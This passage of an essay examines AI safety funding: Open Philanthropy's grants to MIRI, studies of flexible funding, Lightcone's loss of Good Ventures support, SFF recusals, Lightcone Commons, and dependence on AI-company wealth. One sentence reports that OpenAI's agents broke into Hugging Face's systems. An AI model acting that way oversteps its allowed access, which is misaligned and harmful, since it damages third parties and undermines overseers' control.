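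Finally, a funder with doubts can give general support but keep the amount small, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI in 2016. It also gave $100,000 to the Future of Life Institute, a research and outreach group, despite some reservations about the institute's plans. Open Philanthropy had much stronger reservations about MIRI and explained them in unusual detail.

Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers to review five of MIRI's best recent results and commissioned further reviews from eight academics. One of its staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The advisers compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that MIRI's main line of research, agent foundations, had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other work it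 could fund. MIRI had predicted that, without much longer discussions, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made real progress.

Open Philanthropy therefore recommended $500,000 for one year instead of the $1.5M a year for two years it had considered, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) called this its largest grant so far and said the money would fund work on the questions in its two research agendas, one on agent foundations and a newer one on machine learning. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists a broader official purpose, "For general support."

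Open Philanthropy doubted MIRI's main work but still gave it general support, partly because it wasn't sure of its own verdict, since few people were qualified to judge the research. It also thought that MIRI had done good in ways that would have been hard to predict, such as its early writing on how to align an AI's values with human ones, and might do so again. Part of the money was to thank MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

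Open Philanthropy could have restricted its grant to MIRI to the machine learning agenda, which was too new for it to have judged. The restriction might not have changed much, because MIRI already planned to spend a significant part of its research time on that agenda and expected $1.6M to $2M from other sources that year. Open Philanthropy thought one could argue for a grant of anything from nothing to $1.5M a year, and it planned to reassess the grant in more depth after two years.

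Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it had increased its support for MIRI mainly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had given a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. This work belonged to agent foundations, the agenda that Open Philanthropy had doubted, and a grant restricted to machine learning would have excluded it. After weighing its advisers' views, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but it now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, again as general support.

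## What the evidence shows about results and independence

Lightcone's productive 2025 and Open Philanthropy's change of mind about MIRI are each a single case. Neither can show whether flexible funding generally leads to better work, because nobody knows what the same organizations would have done with project grants. The closest thing to a proper test comes from biomedical research.

### Scientists on flexible funding

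In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research funder, appoints scientists for five years and lets them choose what to work on. It usually renews an appointment at least once, and if it drops someone, it phases the money out over two years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, mostly pays for projects that applicants describe in advance. Its grants typically last three to five years, and scientists whose projects fail struggle to renew them.

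The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose careers had looked most like those of the HHMI scientists, then measured how each group's output changed after the appointments.

An HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39%, and of papers among the most-cited 1% by an estimated 96%. But HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' ages. They were also more likely to move into new topics. These results are what we would expect if flexible funding encourages risky projects, as Sabien argued it should at MIRI.

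HHMI picks people it expects to do exceptional work, though, and matching scientists on their past careers can't correct for promise that only HHMI's selectors noticed. The appointments also brought prestige and often more money.

The biggest problem with applying the HHMI study to AI safety grants is that HHMI gave its scientists freedom and security together, so we can't tell from the study how well freedom works without security. A scientist with a five-year appointment can spend two years on an idea that fails and still have three left. An AI safety nonprofit with one year of general support is formally just as free, but it may have to apply for renewal after nine months and will want results to show by then.

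### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

The other large body of evidence is more relevant because it concerns nonprofits, but its design is weaker. By the end of 2024, the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott had given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 nonprofits, almost all of it unrestricted. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which researches how foundations work, surveyed and interviewed recipients over three years. The median gift was $5 million, and many recipients had never received a larger unrestricted gift.

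In the last of the three reports, *Breaking the Mold* (2025), nearly nine in ten surveyed organizations said the gift had strengthened their long-term finances. Leaders described expanding programmes, paying staff better and building reserves. Few recipients reported either of the problems that some foundation staff had worried about: growing too fast and then collapsing once they had spent the money, or losing other donors.

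These are recipients' descriptions of a gift they were very glad to get. Scott's team had also chosen them for being well run, so many would probably have done well anyway. The Center for Effective Philanthropy had itself received a gift from Scott in 2021.

The gifts were also huge. If an organization with a $5M budget receives another $5M, it can do more even if the donor restricts every dollar to its existing programmes. To isolate the effect of flexibility, a researcher would have to compare organizations that received an unrestricted $5M with similar ones that received a restricted $5M. The surveys are better evidence for the narrower claim that large unrestricted gifts don't usually seriously harm the organizations that get them.

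### What carries over to AI safety

No study seems to compare AI safety nonprofits that receive general support with similar ones that receive project grants. A simple comparison would mislead because funders may give general support to stronger organizations. Coefficient Giving's governance call, for example, reserved it for organizations with a record of success. Suppose a funder gives general support to the ten strongest of 30 applicants and project grants to the other 20. The ten will probably do better over the next two years even if the type of grant makes no difference.

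Results are also harder to measure in AI safety than in biomedical research, where citation counts are flawed but available for every paper. Even Habryka wasn't certain that *AI 2027* had done more good than harm.

The HHMI result probably applies best to technical research groups with a strong record, long funding and work that other researchers can judge. It is less relevant to a new policy group. Scott's gifts resemble MIRI's large cryptocurrency donations of 2021, which were also unlikely to recur. Overall, the evidence provides some support for long, flexible funding for people who have already done good work, but very little for the broader claim that removing restrictions from any grant improves the work it funds.

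### What independence consists of

An organization can be independent of its funders in several ways, and the claim that unrestricted money makes it independent does not distinguish them. One is freedom to spend a grant, where the funder can't veto a use of money it has already given. Another is security of renewal, where the organization can expect more money even after doing something the funder dislikes. A third is diversity of funders, where losing any one of them would not be a disaster.

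An organization can be free to spend a grant as it chooses and still depend on the donor. Suppose a nonprofit gets its whole $2M budget from a single donor as general support, renewed yearly. It may spend the money on anything within its mission, but it may have to close if the donor dislikes its work and doesn't renew. A second nonprofit gets $400,000 from each of five donors, all restricted to projects. It has less freedom with each grant, but if it displeases one donor and loses that funding, it keeps 80% of its income.

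Lightcone was much closer to the first position, and its history with Open Philanthropy shows that general support does little to protect an organization once the funder changes its mind.

### Lightcone's grants from Open Philanthropy

In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5M over two years to Lightcone for general support. At the time Lightcone ran LessWrong and offices for people working on the long-term future.

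The next year Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.96M over two years, also as general support. This time it described $2.59M as support for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the other $370,000, an eighth of the total, as an exit grant for everything else Lightcone did. The average fell by about a third, from $2.25M a year to $1.48M.

Habryka later wrote that Lightcone had stopped most of its work on Lightspeed Grants, a programme to help more donors fund projects, largely because Open Philanthropy had cut its support for everything except LessWrong. He also said that Open Philanthropy staff had discouraged him several times from working on Lightspeed and SFF. He had hoped both would bring new funders into the field and make it less dependent on Good Ventures.

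Open Philanthropy had a reasonable case for its decision, since Jaan Tallinn was already using SFF to give away his money and could pay for its development himself. Habryka agreed that this view wasn't crazy. Moskovitz was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have put Habryka off, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. Lightcone's general support had left it legally free to keep building Lightspeed, but the prospect of smaller grants still affected what it built.

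### Why Good Ventures withdrew

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several smaller areas, which together made up less than 5% of its yearly giving, and that by default it would not enter new ones in the near term. It did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving, but people in the field said they included wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds (the question of whether AI systems could matter morally). Good Ventures also stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone.

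Its stated reason was that it wanted a manageable number of strategies that its leaders believed in and had the time and energy to follow. In the online discussion that followed, Moskovitz explained that each area required more from him than money. He gave the example of insect welfare, which he had considered for a long time without becoming convinced. He would rather someone who felt strongly about it took over.

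Open Philanthropy apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise and said it remained closely aligned with Good Ventures. It also called the field's heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. It said it would apply a higher standard to recommendations that took up Good Ventures' limited attention.

Habryka gave a different explanation in a podcast interview. He claimed that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation some time between mid-2023 and early 2024, and that this sharply limited what Open Philanthropy could recommend. He said that even a good project with little risk to Moskovitz's reputation could miss out on funding unless the low risk was obvious, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

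Habryka's account is one-sided. Lightcone had lost its largest funder, and the hosts invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it sent a written response instead. Other people in the discussion thought Moskovitz simply didn't want to be responsible for work he didn't endorse. Moskovitz's own comments fit that reading fairly well, though they also give Habryka some support. He mentioned the burden of defending grants, but said he had mainly meant defending them against criticism from within effective altruism, the movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, to which many of his grantees belonged.

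Whether a donor leaves out of conviction, tiredness or concern for his reputation, the grantee loses the same money, even if its last grant was for general support.

By October 2025 Good Ventures had partly relaxed its withdrawal and was willing to consider work on digital minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. But an organization that had laid off its staff in 2024 would have had to start over.

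### Work that other donors paid for

A funder's limits would be far more serious if they also applied to work that a grantee paid for with other people's money. Good Ventures' public reasons were about what it would fund itself, and Open Philanthropy invited other donors who wanted to support work on digital minds to get in touch. Neither suggests an attempt to stop the work altogether. Coefficient Giving now says that it sometimes offers other funders outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures has declined.

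Separating a grant from an organization's other work is hard in practice, because a grant for AI policy may free some of the organization's other money for insect welfare. A donor who wants no responsibility for the insect work therefore has a reason to look at everything the organization does. General support makes that reason stronger, which can make renewal less secure.

Good Ventures stopped funding Lightcone entirely, including LessWrong, but the case doesn't settle whether it objected to the organization as a whole or just no longer wanted to support LessWrong either. There is better evidence of an indirect effect. When Habryka described people at Open Philanthropy becoming more cautious, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect, said he had not intended it, and offered to try to reduce it. People can avoid a topic because of what they guess a donor wants, even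 when the donor has set no rule about it.

### Why SFF could not fill the gap

SFF was the obvious alternative. Tallinn had long supported Lightcone's work, and SFF's grants were nearly always general support. But about half of SFF's evaluators had to recuse themselves from judging Lightcone because of their ties to it.

To see why that matters, suppose Tallinn gives each of twelve evaluators $1M to allocate, and each would like to give Lightcone $100,000. Lightcone would receive $1.2M. If six recuse themselves, it receives $600,000, even though nobody thinks any less of it. (SFF's real method is more complicated, and the remaining evaluators could choose to give more.)

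Recusal is a sensible rule, and in such a small field it will come up often. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve evaluators, and the nine it named included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who both help lead MIRI, an applicant in the same round. An organization that works with nearly everyone, as Lightcone does, will lose more potential supporters to recusal than one that works with few others.

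Lightcone also received only half of each SFF recommendation in cash. The other half repaid an advance it had taken for its settlement with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. FTX's bankruptcy estate had tried to recover money that the exchange's charitable arm had given Lightcone. In the example above, Lightcone would receive $300,000 in new cash from twelve evaluators who had all wanted to fund it. Lightcone had already used the advance, so the repayments weren't a loss in the ordinary sense, but the money repaid wasn't available for salaries.

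FTX had also seemed like a solution to the field's dependence on Good Ventures. Moskovitz wrote that when FTX appeared, he felt that the field would soon have several funders. Lightcone instead had to reach a settlement over the money from its second large funder, and its third could pay only part of what that funder's evaluators might have wanted to give.

In its December 2025 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure said that many past institutional funders had stopped or cut back their support because of "political or institutional constraints", although they still thought it was cost-effective. Individual donors had kept it going, but it had less than a month of runway. Its income had become less dependent on any one funder and less secure.

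### Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Lightcone started its own grantmaking platform, Lightcone Commons, which lets donors read applications and evaluators' opinions before committing money. Each donor ranks the projects or evaluators they want to support, and donors who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round.

Suppose one donor has $10M to give and another has $5M, and both want a project to receive $150,000. The first pays $100,000 and the second pays $50,000. If the smaller donor leaves, the larger one can cover the full amount by giving less to the projects it ranks lowest. A project that several donors rank highly is therefore fairly well protected against losing one of them, but a project that only the departing donor liked gets nothing.

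No donor or evaluator on the platform can block another's grant, unlike at a foundation where everything depends on one family's approval. Recipients' freedom to spend the money still depends on the terms of each grant.

The launch announcement gave a tentative list of first-round funders:

| Funder | Planned amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if others gave $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M |
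| Two anonymous donors | at least $3M and $2M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2M |
| ARM Fund (AI Risk Mitigation Fund) | about $2M |
| Two smaller donors | about $0.3M together |

Planned contributions total roughly $24.3M, of which Tallinn and Moskovitz account for about 62%. Caleb Parikh heads both funds on the list. Without Moskovitz and Tallinn, the planned contributions come to $9.3M, slightly less than Tallinn's condition required. Moskovitz's departure could therefore in principle have put $15M at risk, although the anonymous donors might have given more than their minimum.

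Moskovitz planned to give $10M over the first year if the first round went well. This plan and his gift to MIRI in January 2026 suggest that he was still interested in the people around Lightcone after Good Ventures refused to fund it.

Lightcone Commons has since decided its first-round grants. Each donor can leave before the next round, so one completed round isn't enough to tell whether donors will stay after the platform funds something they find embarrassing.

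The platform may also make Lightcone less reliant on gifts. It charges donors 3% of what they give, with discounts for large amounts, and a further 2% goes to evaluators. At the full rate, $20M of grants would bring Lightcone $600,000. Four such rounds a year would bring $2.4M, more than the roughly $2M Lightcone needed in donations for 2026, though running the platform costs money too. But most of the fees would come from Tallinn and Moskovitz, so Lightcone would still have reason to care what they thought of it.

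### Money from AI company staff

A much larger change may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Coefficient Giving's head, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That projection covers all causes, but if 2.5% of the money went to AI safety, it would be $1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026.

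Part of the condition has already been met. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192* that Anthropic had filed for its listing in late October 2026. A month later, Chen (2026) noted in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that the company had gone public.

Hundreds of new donors would be better than one or two, but they would hold similar shares, so their wealth would rise and fall together. Suppose an organization has three equal donors, each with a 10% chance of stopping in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.1%. If all three stop whenever AI shares crash, and only then, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single donor.

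Existing funders don't offer much of a hedge. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic, and Chen suspects that their wealth depends heavily on AI. One commenter on Chen's questions cited an AI model's estimate of a 10% chance that the leading companies would lose about 80% of their value within two years, and would have guessed higher. Another thought such a loss might not matter much, since AI safety funding may be worth less if AI has stalled. Organizations would still have rent and salaries to pay, however.

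Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. The example is Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit with a $36M grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought Redwood in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A fall in share prices could shrink the budgets of groups like Redwood, but it wouldn't let OpenAI tell them what to write.

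Influence through donors is a separate risk. A policy group that got most of its money as unrestricted gifts from Anthropic employees would be free to campaign for a law that would halve the value of Anthropic's shares, but its staff would know that the campaign might cost their donors a lot of money. Some of those donors may support the law anyway, because they joined the company out of worry about AI. The conflict is also smaller for donors who have already sold their shares and put the proceeds in a charitable account invested in other things. Doing so also makes their giving less exposed to a crash.

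New donors may also turn to the same few advisers. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. If a hundred new donors all follow one adviser's list, that adviser's decision to leave an organization off it means that none of them will fund the organization.
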